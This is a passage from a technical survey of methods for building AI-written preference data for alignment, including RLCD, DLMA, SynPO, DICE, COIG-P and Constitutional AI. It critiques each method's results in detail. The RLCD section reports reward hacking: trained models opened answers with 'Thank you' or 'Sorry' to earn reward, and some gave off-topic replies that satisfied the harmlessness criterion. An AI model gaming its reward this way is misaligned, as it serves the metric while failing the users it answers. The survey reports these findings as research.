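They tested three tasks, with about 40,000 starting prompts for each. For helpfulness, they used only the pair of descriptions above. For harmlessness, they wrote sixteen pairs, such as "ethical response" and "unethical response", and drew one at random each time. For story outlines, they used three pairs of opening lines. In one pair, the positive line contained "some interesting twists and turns" and the negative line contained "a very generic outline".

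Yang and colleagues then used the pairs for classic RLHF instead of DPO, with PPO as the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Results with 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter writers

The main comparison was with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model samples two answers to the same prompt and labels them itself. Every experiment trained LLaMA-7B. It also wrote the pairs in one set of experiments, but LLaMA-30B wrote them in the other, so those answers were off-policy.

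People compared 200 pairs of final answers per test on an eight-point scale. Yang and colleagues converted the ratings so that the two methods' scores add up to 9, which makes 4.5 a tie. GPT-4 compared 1,000 pairs per test.

| Test | 7B writer: people's scores, RLCD to RLAIF | 7B writer: GPT-4 prefers RLCD | 30B writer: people's scores, RLCD to RLAIF | 30B writer: GPT-4 prefers RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
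| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 84.8% | 4.71 to 4.29 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | 4.64 to 4.36 | 71.0% | 4.50 to 4.50 | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 85.4% | 4.51 to 4.49 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 78.5% | 4.76 to 4.24 | 35.9% |

RLCD clearly beat RLAIF when the smaller model wrote the preference pairs. When the larger model wrote them, people saw almost no difference between the two methods, but GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines by a wide margin.

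Another experiment explains much of this change. Yang and colleagues kept the answers from the contrasting prompts but had the model that wrote them judge and relabel them. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the system trained on the original prompt labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the test. With the 30B model, it did so in 36% to 55%. The 7B model could write a better and a worse answer on request, but it could not reliably tell which was which. The prompt labels lose this advantage as models become better judges, and today's models are far better judges than LLaMA-30B.

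RLCD's large wins at 7B should also be discounted somewhat. On the helpfulness prompts, its final answers averaged 118 tokens and RLAIF's only 35, so length may explain part of the preference for RLCD. The RLAIF baseline was also very weak. On human-labelled harmlessness pairs, its reward model matched the human label only 35.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while RLCD's matched it 52.4% of the time. When human-labelled pairs made up 20% of both methods' training data, GPT-4 preferred RLCD on helpfulness 55.8% of the time, down from 85.4%.

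### How often the prompt label is wrong

A negative prompt makes a bad answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Yang and colleagues checked the labels with a separate reward model trained on human preferences:

| Writer | Labels | Correct on harmlessness | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | From the prompts (RLCD) | 54% | 68% |
| LLaMA-7B | From the model as judge (RLAIF) | 44% | 56% |
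| LLaMA-30B | From the prompts (RLCD) | 60% | 74% |
| LLaMA-30B | From the model as judge (RLAIF) | 46% | 66% |

The prompt labels were better in every case, but for harmlessness at 7B they were barely better than chance. The reward model used to check them also makes mistakes, so their true accuracy may be somewhat higher.

Yang and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical argument for prompt labels. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average set by the prompt. A judge estimates each answer's quality with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. If both answers come from the same prompt, the judge orders 75% of all pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of close pairs, whose qualities differ by at most 0.2. If the answers come from two prompts whose averages are 3 apart, the prompt label is correct for about 98% of all pairs and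 57.4% of close pairs.

Real prompts seem to fall far short of that separation. In this model, the measured accuracies of 54% to 74% correspond to averages only about 0.1 to 0.9 apart. At those distances the prompt label is right on at most 52.3% of close pairs, slightly less often than the hypothetical judge. LLaMA's actual judgements were much worse than this judge's, so prompt labels could still have been the better choice. But contrasting prompts probably help mainly by widening the gap as the model writes the answers, which produces fewer close pairs, whereas a score-gap threshold removes close pairs afterwards.

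### Answers that are bad in an obvious way

A model can learn the wrong lesson from a correctly labelled pair if the two answers differ in some trivial way. In early tests, Yang and colleagues noticed that models trained with RLCD quickly learned to begin most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", because this was an easy way to earn reward. They removed many references to politeness from the prompts to prevent this.

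When RLCD's prompts mentioned harmlessness but not helpfulness, the trained model often gave answers that had nothing to do with the conversation. An irrelevant answer to an offensive question is rarely harmful, so it meets the harmlessness criterion. GPT-4 still judged RLCD's answers less harmful than RLAIF's in 80.3% of comparisons, because it was not asked to judge relevance.

One of the negative prompts for story outlines has a similar weakness, because it makes the assistant announce an outline "on a slightly different topic" before writing it. The rejected outline is then easy to recognise as off-topic, but a model learns little from the pair about what separates a good outline from a mediocre one. Yang and colleagues warn that every pair becomes trivial if the prompts differ too much, and they suggest weaker contrasts for larger models.

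### DLMA: scoring answers by their probabilities

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) kept RLCD's prompts but added a check on the resulting pairs. In its method, DLMA, the model scores its own answers by computing how probable each one is under each of the two prompts, rather than by writing a verdict.

Let $x$ be the question, $p_+$ and $p_-$ the positive and negative prompts, and $y_+$ and $y_-$ the answers they produced. The score is

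$$R = \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_+ \mid p_-, x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_- \mid p_-, x)}$$

Each fraction measures how much more likely the model is to write that answer when asked for a good one than when asked for a bad one. For example:

| Answer | Log-probability under $p_+$ | Log-probability under $p_-$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_+$ | −80 | −92 | 12 |
| $y_-$ | −95 | −77 | −18 |

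The score is 12 − (−18) = 30. A general, harmless answer that is equally likely under both prompts has a difference of 0, however fluent it is.

Liu and colleagues justify the method token by token. They assume that a token which improves the answer is more likely under the positive prompt, and that the log of the ratio between its probabilities under the positive and negative prompts equals the reward it adds. Summed over all tokens, these log ratios give the answer's reward minus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when we subtract one answer's total from the other's. They concede that the assumption may be "a little strong".

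In practice the score worked much better than asking the same model for a verdict. The table shows how often each method agreed with people on 1,000 pairs that the model had written itself under contrasting prompts:

| Model | Written verdict | Probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.6% | 80.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | not reported |

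Most pairs scored above 0, so the score usually just confirmed the prompt label, and some of the 79.4% therefore comes from the prompts. But the score also contains information beyond the label, since GPT-4 still agreed more often with the higher scores when the model wrote both answers under the same prompt.

The method fails on answers from other sources. On the existing pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, its agreement with people fell to 51.0% for the 7B model and 53.6% for the 13B one. Liu and colleagues suggest that these answers differ in many ways besides harmlessness, and that the two prompts don't capture those differences. This kind of probability score would therefore be a poor choice for pool-scoring, where most answers come from other models.

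### Turning the score into a margin

DLMA brings its score into the DPO loss by subtracting a margin from the implicit reward gap $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DLMA}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m - \beta_1 \,\text{clamp}(R)\big)\Big]$$

The clamp keeps $R$ between −40 and 40 so that extreme scores cannot dominate, and $\beta_1$ is 0.2. The pair above has a score of 30, so its margin is 6. The gradient weight becomes $\sigma(6-m)$, which starts at 0.998 instead of DPO's 0.5 and falls to 0.5 only when $m$ reaches 6, a log-ratio difference of 60 if $\beta = 0.1$. By then, plain DPO would have almost stopped training on the pair, with a weight of 0.002.

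Liu and colleagues give four questions with the scores of their answer pairs. Their settings imply the following margins and weights:

| Question | Score $R$ | Margin | Weight at the start | Log-ratio difference at which the weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to make someone cry | −6.0 | −1.2 | 0.23 | −12 |
| How to run a property scam | 6.5 | 1.3 | 0.79 | 13 |
| How to break up a marriage | 29.9 | 6.0 | 0.997 | 60 |
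| How to embarrass someone in revenge | 50.2, clamped to 40 | 8.0 | 0.9997 | 80 |

In the first question, the "bad" prompt gave the better answer. The model suggested cutting onions under the negative prompt, but telling the person that you had never loved them under the positive one. The negative score correctly indicates that the label is wrong, but the loss still pushes the model towards the cruel answer, with a little less than half the usual starting weight. Swapping the answers or dropping the pair would be an easy fix.

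Low positive scores are unreliable too. On PKU-SafeRLHF questions, GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's answer in 35% of pairs with scores from 0 to 10 and in 80% of those with scores above 30, with ties among the remaining pairs. A threshold of 30 would give more reliable labels, but DLMA keeps every pair and sets a smaller margin for those with low scores.

GPT-4 also compared the full 7B system with versions that lacked one part. The full system won 53% of comparisons and lost 24% against a version that wrote both answers under the same prompt. Against a version without the score, it won 30% and lost 17%. Both parts therefore helped, but contrasting prompts helped more than the score. DLMA also beat RLCD, by 43% to 25% on PKU-SafeRLHF, but it both adds the score and replaces PPO with DPO, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

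DLMA even beat DPO on the dataset's human-labelled pairs, by 45% to 34%. Its labels weren't necessarily better than people's, because the human-labelled answers came from other sources, while DLMA's came from the model being trained. The second round of DLMA beat the first by 33% to 23%, but the third beat the second by only 21% to 18%.

### Improving a draft: SynPO and SGPO

Developers can have a model improve an ordinary answer, and use the original as the rejected one, instead of asking for a bad answer. The rejected answer is then a plausible one that the model would actually write, rather than an exaggeratedly bad one.

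Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, call their version SynPO. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model answers 18,000 seed prompts, for which GPT-4 Turbo has also written answers.
2. A copy of the initial model learns to turn the current model's answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. This copy is the improver.
3. The current model answers 50,000 new prompts, which another copy of the initial model has written from random keywords, and the improver rewrites these answers. The rewritten answers are the chosen ones.
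4. The initial model answers the same prompts, and its answers are the rejected ones.
5. A reward model scores both sides, and only pairs with a large score gap stay in the training data.

After the first round, the rejected answer comes from the initial model instead of being the draft that the improver rewrote. The initial model is weaker, so the gap stays wide as the current model improves. The last step shows that Dong and colleagues don't rely on the improver alone to make the label correct either.

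After four rounds of SynPO, the length-controlled win rate of Mistral 7B had risen from 6.6% to 34.0%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 5.4% to 32.1%. Four rounds of self-rewarding brought them to 26.1% and 24.8%. The self-rewarding models had also trained on the GPT-4 Turbo answers, so those answers alone don't explain SynPO's lead. After one round, however, SynPO was well behind for Mistral, at 13.3% against 19.5% for self-rewarding.

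*SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model to write a draft and improve it. The draft itself is the rejected answer, and the improved version is the chosen one. To teach the model how to improve drafts, GPT-4 Turbo first rewrites some of the model's answers using a good reference answer as a guide, with instructions to change as little as possible and not to exceed the reference in quality. The model trains once on these rewrites. It then improves its own drafts, again with a reference answer in the prompt, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.

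When GPT-4 Turbo compared its own rewrites with the drafts, it chose the rewrite as better 87.0% of the time on UltraFeedback prompts and 86.5% on another dataset. So at least some pairs built this way will have the wrong label, and the smaller model's own rewrites are probably less reliable than GPT-4 Turbo's.

SGPO and SynPO are based on opposite views of the best score gap. SynPO discards pairs with small gaps, while Lee and colleagues, who developed SGPO, argue that large gaps make training harder because the chosen answer is beyond the model's ability. They report that SGPO improves on DPO's length-controlled win rate by up to 16.02% for Qwen2.5 7B and 6.28% for Llama 3 8B. But the two systems also differ in their losses, improvers and data, so comparing their results can't show which view is right.

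### DICE: scoring with an earlier round of DPO

DLMA compares one model's probabilities under two prompts, while DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), compares two models' probabilities under the same prompt. DICE starts with a DPO-trained model and scores each new answer by its implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio between that model and its reference. If DPO raised one answer's log-probability from −100 to −80 and another's from −90 to −85, then with $\beta = 0.1$ their rewards are 2 and 0.5. The first is the better candidate for the chosen answer, even though the reference model was less likely to write it. The model then trains on the new pairs with DPO.

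After two rounds, DICE raised the length-controlled win rate by more than 8% for both starting models, Zephyr 7B and a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B. It also performed about as well as separate reward models trained on the same original preference pairs.

DICE needs those original pairs, whether people or another model labelled them. Every implicit reward is zero until DPO begins, so all of its information about which answers are better comes from the preferences in that first round. The experiments also reuse some of the original pairs when training on the new ones, which may limit drift. If the first round of DPO biased the model toward long answers, the implicit reward will have the same bias, and training only on newly scored pairs would strengthen it. The original labels don't depend on the model's current scores, so they can counteract some of its errors, unless the bias was already in the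 original data.

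## Fifteen models write and eight score: the COIG-P dataset

DLMA's probability score doesn't suit answers from other models, so datasets that pool answers from many models need judges that can rate any answer. COIG-P (Chinese Open Instruction Generalist – Preference) is a Chinese dataset of about a million preference pairs in which language models wrote and scored every answer. It builds on the design of UltraFeedback, a 2023 English dataset, but changes the scoring.

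### UltraFeedback: seventeen writers and one judge

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of seventeen, answer each one. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. It included several sizes of the same model family so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers, and a trained model couldn't treat style as a sign of quality.

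GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: following the instruction, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. Each rating prompt contained all four answers and a written description of every score, and GPT-4 had to give a reason for each rating. The dataset has 340,025 of the 383,802 possible pairs, and ties probably account for most of the missing ones.

GPT-4 also gave each answer a single overall score in a separate prompt. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four aspect scores and another on the overall scores, adding the same open preference datasets to both. On four sets of human-labelled pairs, the model trained on aspect scores was right 71.0% of the time, and the one trained on overall scores 69.9%. Most of the difference came from one set, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. The aspect scores may have worked better because their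 criteria were more specific, or because GPT-4 rated the four answers side by side.

*COIG-P* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025; a different Wu from the one behind Meta-Rewarding) raises two objections to UltraFeedback: a single judge may pass its biases on to the whole dataset, and four separate scores make it hard to pick good pairs. The second objection is weak, since averaging the four scores solves the problem and did slightly better than a single score. The peer-reviewed version (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) repeats only the first objection.

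### Collecting the questions

The questions cover six domains: chat, logic, maths, code, role-play and continuing a novel. They come from Chinese question-and-answer sites and forums (Baidu Zhidao, Baidu Tieba and Zhihu), from Chinese administrative aptitude tests, and from translated open datasets. Wu and colleagues removed near-duplicates by dropping one of any two questions whose semantic similarity exceeded 0.85.

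Qwen2-72B then scored the questions, and the researchers dropped those with low scores. In the 2025 version, the pass mark is 5 and the criterion is whether a typical user might ask the question. In the 2026 version, the pass mark is 6 and the criteria are harmlessness, helpfulness and accuracy. Both versions end up with 92,784 questions, so one description is probably wrong.

Fifteen models answered every question, for a total of about 1.39 million answers. Most of the models are Chinese, including DeepSeek V2, Doubao-Pro, GLM-4, Moonshot and two models each from the Qwen and Yi families. The others are Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three GPT models.

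### What the judges look for

The judge gets one question and one answer, writes an analysis and gives a score from 1 to 10. Each domain has its own prompt. The ones for chat and maths describe the scores roughly as follows:

| Score | Chat | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Serious errors or invented content, very little help, possibly harmful | Wrong answer and badly flawed reasoning, or no working |
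| 3–4 | Some help and broadly right, but with errors and gaps | Possibly the right answer, but with faulty reasoning or much of the working missing |
| 5–6 | Right, helpful and clear, with small flaws or some requirements unmet | Right answer and method, but incomplete or unclear working |
| 7–8 | Right, very helpful and almost flawless | Right answer with complete, clear working, a little thin in places |
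| 9–10 | Entirely right, thorough and flawless | Entirely right, with very full working and well-explained concepts |

Two rules override these descriptions. In chat, a harmful answer gets a 1, however useful it is, and the right response to a harmful question is a refusal. The prompts for code, logic, role-play and novels contain the same rule about harm, but the maths prompt does not. In maths, a solution with a wrong final answer can get at most 5. The maths score also depends on whether the notation is correct and whether the solution would help someone learn.

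The maths scoring rules can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. A well-presented solution with a wrong result may get a 5, while a correct result with hardly any working may get a 3, a gap of 2 in favor of the wrong answer. The maths prompt also gives the judge no reference solution, although Zheng and colleagues found that providing one sharply reduced GPT-4's grading errors.

### One score per answer

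The 2025 version lists eight judges: Claude 3.5, DeepSeek V2, Doubao-Pro, GLM-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen2-72B and Moonshot. It doesn't explain how their scores combine. According to the 2026 version, Wu and colleagues draw one of the eight at random for each question to score the answers, and no model scores its own answers. Each answer therefore seems to get only one score rather than an average of several.

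Because only one judge scores each question's answers, a judge that overrates long answers affects about an eighth of the questions instead of all of them, but no other judge corrects its scores on those questions. Averaging the scores of all eight judges would reduce the effect of some individual biases within each pair, though not the errors that judges share, and would take about 11 million ratings instead of 1.4 million.

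All eight judges are also writers, so one of the fifteen answers always comes from whichever judge Wu and colleagues draw. The rule against self-scoring leaves it unclear how that answer gets a score. If they leave it out, only fourteen answers remain, yet they write that they pair all fifteen. If a second judge scores it, some pairs compare scores from two judges, and a gap of 2 may only mean that one judge tends to give higher scores.

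Another drawback of rating answers one at a time is that similar answers often get identical scores, according to *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which describes another Chinese dataset with model labels. Its judges compare two answers at a time, in both orders. For COIG-P's fifteen answers per question, this would take 210 judgements instead of 15. *TaP* keeps the number of comparisons down by first cutting the 65 answers to each prompt to five. Identical scores also matter less for COIG-P because it discards close pairs.

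### From 105 possible pairs to eleven

According to the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues sampled two answers at random for each question and kept the pair if the score gap was large enough. That would give at most 92,784 pairs, but the dataset has over a million. The 2026 version gives a more plausible account:

1. Discard every answer with a score below 5.
2. Pair the answers to each question in every possible way. Fifteen answers make 105 pairs.
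3. Keep the pairs with a score gap of at least 2, a threshold that Wu and colleagues chose by experiment. (In their diagram of the process, the gap has to be more than 2.)

About 10% of the 9.7 million possible pairs survive, or eleven per question, but the domains differ widely:

| Domain | Questions | Pairs | Pairs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37,323 | 702,398 | 18.8 |
| Maths | 27,259 | 155,872 | 5.7 |
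| Logic | 8,816 | 54,617 | 6.2 |
| Code | 7,774 | 40,213 | 5.2 |
| Novel | 6,682 | 34,483 | 5.2 |
| Role-play | 4,930 | 19,363 | 3.9 |

Chat supplies 40% of the questions but 70% of the pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to chat questions being simpler. The minimum score of 5 may be part of the reason, since more answers to easy questions score above it, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers.

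A chosen answer now needs at least a 7, so the minimum score also rules out choosing a maths solution that the judge marks as wrong. This fixes the ordering problem in the maths prompt. But an answer that the judge marks as harmful gets a 1 and drops out, so hardly any pair contrasts a safe answer with a harmful one. The remaining pairs mostly contrast acceptable answers with very good ones, and a developer who wants to train a model to avoid harm would need other data.

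The published pairs may not all follow this rule. In a role-play example that Wu and colleagues print, the user asks the model to play a criminal called Ghost, and the rejected answer talks about Ghost in the third person. In a novel example, the user wants a horror scene, and the rejected answer is a commentary on one. The scoring prompts give 1 or 2 points to answers that abandon the role or stray from the opening text, so either the judges scored these answers higher than the prompts specify, or some answers that scored below 5 stayed in the dataset.

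### A wrong proof among the chosen answers

The printed examples also include one clear success of the judging and one failure. The success is a logic puzzle about a 29-question test, where the task is to find the smallest number of questions that a student with 60 points could have left blank. The chosen answer is 3, which is correct, and the rejected answer is 16.

The maths example asks for a proof that a set $X$ has at most four elements. We are given a collection of three-element subsets of $X$, such that any two elements of $X$ appear together in exactly $k$ of the subsets. We can also split $X$ into two parts so that every subset in the collection has elements in both.

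The chosen proof gives $\binom{a}{3} + \binom{b}{3}$ as an upper bound on the number of subsets in the collection, where $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the parts. But this expression counts the three-element subsets that lie entirely inside one part, which the problem excludes. The next step is the claim that $kn(n-1)/6$, where $n$ is the size of $X$, grows much faster than this expression. For a fixed $k$ it grows more slowly, because it is quadratic and the other is cubic.

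A valid proof is short. Each subset in the collection contains two pairs of elements that cross between the parts and one pair that doesn't. Every pair appears equally often, so there must be twice as many crossing pairs as non-crossing ones:

$$ab = 2\left[\binom{a}{2} + \binom{b}{2}\right] = a^2 - a + b^2 - b$$

This gives $a + b = a^2 + b^2 - ab$, and the right-hand side is never less than $(a+b)^2/4$. So $a+b$ can't exceed 4.

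The rejected answer is no better, since it opens with a supposed six-element example of such a set, which would disprove the claim. A model trained on this pair learns to prefer one bad proof to another. We can't tell from one example how common such pairs are.

### The human check

Wu and colleagues had postgraduate students check 240 pairs, 40 from each domain. The students judged whether the chosen answer fitted human preferences better than the rejected one, and whether it was correct. The paper's 2025 version mentions two students and its 2026 version mentions three, but the results are identical. Accuracy was 90.83% overall (218 of 240 pairs), with 95% for chat and code, 90% for logic, novels and role-play, and 85% for maths.

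Weighting the domains by their real share of the pairs raises the accuracy to about 93%, because chat dominates. That would still leave about 70,000 faulty pairs in the dataset. The figures for single domains are rough. With 34 of 40 maths pairs correct, the true rate could plausibly be between 71% and 93%.

The check was probably not blind either, because its criteria refer to the "chosen" and the "rejected" answer. If the students knew the models' verdict before giving their own, they were more likely to agree with it. For comparison, when Jin and colleagues had three PhD students choose between two answers or declare a tie, any two of the students agreed on only 77% to 80% of pairs.

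Every pair in the COIG-P check had already passed the score-gap threshold, so the result can't show how much the threshold helped. To find out, Wu and colleagues would have had to check some of the discarded pairs too. If 90% of those were also in the right order, the filter would have removed mostly good data.

### Gains on AlignBench

Wu and colleagues trained five models on COIG-P with DPO, for one pass through the data and with $\beta = 0.1$. Three of the five come from Infinity-Instruct, a series of open models with extra instruction tuning. GPT-4o graded the answers on AlignBench:

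| Model | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.90 | 6.02 | 0.12 | 2.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 5.35 | 5.47 | 0.12 | 2.2% |
| Infinity-Instruct Mistral 7B | 3.73 | 3.98 | 0.25 | 6.7% |
| Infinity-Instruct Qwen2 7B | 4.96 | 5.37 | 0.41 | 8.3% |
| Infinity-Instruct Llama 3 8B | 3.83 | 4.30 | 0.47 | 12.3% |

The gains of "2% to 12%" in the paper's abstract are relative, so the largest is less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The two strongest models gained the least. Qwen2.5 improved in maths, logic, writing and role-play but got slightly worse at basic language tasks, Chinese comprehension and professional knowledge.

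GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, scored others and then graded the trained models, so some of the gain may only reflect the kind of answer GPT-4o rates highly. The two gains of 0.12 could also be within the noise of a single training run.

### One model with two different scores

To compare datasets, Wu and colleagues trained Infinity-Instruct Qwen2 7B on five other Chinese preference datasets, and on each domain of COIG-P by itself:

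| Training data | Pairs | AlignBench score |
|---|---|---|
| COIG-P, all domains | 1,006,946 | 5.47 or 5.37 |
| COIG-P, novel only | 34,483 | 5.29 |
| ZAKE | 77,000 | 5.11 |
| COIG-P, chat only | 702,398 | 4.97 |
| No preference training | 0 | 4.96 |
| COIG-P, logic only | 54,617 | 4.87 |
| COIG-P, role-play only | 19,363 | 4.87 |
| COIG-P, maths only | 155,872 | 4.76 |
| Huozi | 16,000 | 4.75 |
| Zhihu-RLHF | 3,000 | 4.75 |
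| COIG-P, code only | 40,213 | 4.72 |
| RLHF-CN | 344,000 | 3.79 |
| CValues | 145,000 | 3.54 |

The top row has two scores because the paper gives the model trained on all of COIG-P 5.37 in the main results but 5.47 in the comparisons between datasets and between domains. The ten sub-scores listed with the 5.47 are identical to those of Qwen2-7B-Instruct in the main results, so someone almost certainly copied the wrong row. The 2026 version repeats the mistake. The correct score is probably 5.37, which fits both its sub-scores and the reported gain of 8.26%.

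COIG-P still comes first with 5.37, but its lead over ZAKE shrinks from 0.36 to 0.26. Its lead over the novel domain alone shrinks from 0.18 to 0.08, which is too small to support the paper's conclusion that mixing the domains works better than any one of them.

Training on more pairs doesn't reliably improve a model. The 702,398 chat pairs raised the score by only 0.01, while about a twentieth as many pairs on novels raised it by 0.33. Training on novels also raised the maths sub-score from 4.65 to 5.74, while training on maths raised it only to 4.78. Wu and colleagues suggest that better language skills helped the novel-trained model reason, but its logic score fell slightly. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the runs weren't repeated.

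Training on CValues or RLHF-CN sharply lowered AlignBench scores. But the paper that introduced CValues is about safety and responsibility, which none of AlignBench's eight categories measures, so the low score doesn't show that CValues fails at its purpose.

### A reward model in place of the judges

Judging 1.4 million answers with large models is expensive, so Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, using the Bradley-Terry loss and half of COIG-P. The reward model scored 430,000 samples in 40 GPU hours, or about three per second on one GPU.

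The COIG-P paper also introduces CRBench, a benchmark of 1,040 pairs for testing scorers. Three postgraduates checked candidate pairs from COIG-P and kept those with a well-formed question and a correct chosen answer that was better than the rejected one. A scorer gets a pair right if it rates the chosen answer higher, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Domain | COIG-P reward model | RM-Mistral-7B | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o |
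|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.71% | 65.87% | 74.13% | 86.73% |
| Chat | 79.07% | 86.82% | 86.82% | 96.12% |
| Logic | 69.60% | 61.33% | 74.67% | 88.27% |
| Maths | 66.79% | 61.68% | 61.68% | 72.63% |
| Code | 92.08% | 90.10% | 92.08% | 98.02% |
| Role-play | 43.75% | 53.75% | 75.00% | 93.75% |
| Novel | 62.96% | 49.38% | 70.37% | 91.36% |

Four other reward models scored between 44% and 56%. The COIG-P reward model had an advantage over them because it had trained on pairs from the same pipeline. It still did worse than guessing on role-play, the domain with the fewest training pairs.

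GPT-4o also had an advantage, because it was one of the eight judges that labelled COIG-P. If it scored an eighth of the benchmark pairs and repeated every one of those verdicts, it would still need to be right on about 85% of the rest to reach 86.73%. Repeating its own labels can therefore explain only about two points of its 17-point lead over the reward model.

That lead almost vanished when the two scorers filtered training data. Wu and colleagues took the answers to 1,000 questions, let each scorer select the pairs, and trained Infinity-Instruct Qwen2 7B on the result. With the reward model's selection it scored 5.26 on AlignBench, and with GPT-4o's it scored 5.28. (The 2026 version changes the second figure to 5.32 without explanation.)

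The two versions also describe different filters. In the 2025 version, the scorer removes a pair if it gives the chosen answer a lower score than the rejected one, so every remaining pair keeps the order the original judges gave it. In the 2026 version, the scorer rates the answers again and the usual rules apply, including the gap of 2. Those rules are based on a ten-point scale, which a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't have.

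Wu and colleagues concede that 1,000 questions are too few to expect large differences. But training on those questions, about 1% of the total, raised the untrained model's AlignBench score from 4.96 to 5.26, roughly three-quarters of the gain from the full dataset. If so little data produces most of the improvement, AlignBench may not be sensitive enough to distinguish a good filter from a mediocre one.

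## How model labels compare with human labels

COIG-P's checkers accepted 90.83% of its pairs, but they were reviewing verdicts that models had already given, so the figure doesn't measure how often models and people independently pick the same answer. Whether model labels can replace human ones depends on that rate, on how often two people agree, and on whether training on either kind of label gives an equally good model. If a labeller disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs, and people disagree with each other about as often, then it agrees with people about as well as another person would. Its labels may also train a good model despite their errors.

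### Constitutional AI: model labels for harmlessness

The first large attempt came from Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful output, criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle, and rewrites it. It repeats this several times with randomly drawn principles.
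2. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produces a new model, which writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
3. A model reads both answers and one principle, and answers a multiple-choice question about which answer is better.
4. A reward model learns from these labels and from people's helpfulness labels, and reinforcement learning then trains the new model against it.

The "constitution" is a list of roughly ten principles. Apart from a few worked examples in the prompts, it is the only human guidance on what counts as harmful.

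Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two answers, using 438 pairs with known rankings. They wrote 217 of these pairs to be harder, because models already ranked well over 90% of the original 221 correctly. Larger models did better, and reasoning step by step helped considerably. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

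Crowdworkers then compared the finished models and found the constitutional one less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the models differed in more than their labels, because only the constitutional one had gone through the rewriting stage. The crowdworkers were also told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers in Anthropic's earlier data, so the model trained on that data was marked down for evasiveness it had learned from its labels. Human labels can evidently contain preferences that developers don't want, but this experiment doesn't show which labels are more accurate.

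### RLAIF vs. RLHF: the same pairs with two sets of labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* made the cleaner comparison. In it, Google researchers had PaLM 2 Large relabel pairs that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each to train the same small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

The labelling prompt contains instructions, the two answers and sometimes a few worked examples. It ends with words such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers compute how likely the model is to continue with "1" or "2" rather than reading a written verdict. They do this with the answers in both orders and average the results. If an answer gets a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is 0.6. The reward model trains on that 0.6, whereas standard DPO would use only which answer won.

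Correcting for position bias matters most for small labellers. When the order of the two responses was swapped, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in 18% of pairs and PaLM 2 Extra-Small in 56%. The large model usually favored the first position and the smaller ones the second, so developers can't correct for the bias by assuming it has the same direction in every model.

With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large's labels matched human labels on 78.0% of pairs of forum-post summaries, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Asking the model for its reasoning usually raised agreement slightly. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised agreement on harmlessness but lowered it on summaries, where eight examples cut it from 77.4% to 69.8%.

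The model agreed with the human label on 78.0% of the summary pairs where the labeller had been highly confident. People agree with each other on an estimated 73% to 77% of the summary pairs, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the high-confidence pairs are presumably easier.

A model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular answer in every pair. Two random people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a labeller that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.85, people agree with each other on 74.5% of pairs and the labeller agrees with them on 85%. This advantage disappears if people are unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, because no labeller can beat chance on an even split. So when people agree on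 75% of pairs, the best possible labeller would agree with them on between 75% and about 85%.

The more important result is what happened after training. People ranked the models' answers, and the table shows how often they preferred the first model named, before and after a correction for length:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
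| Model labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
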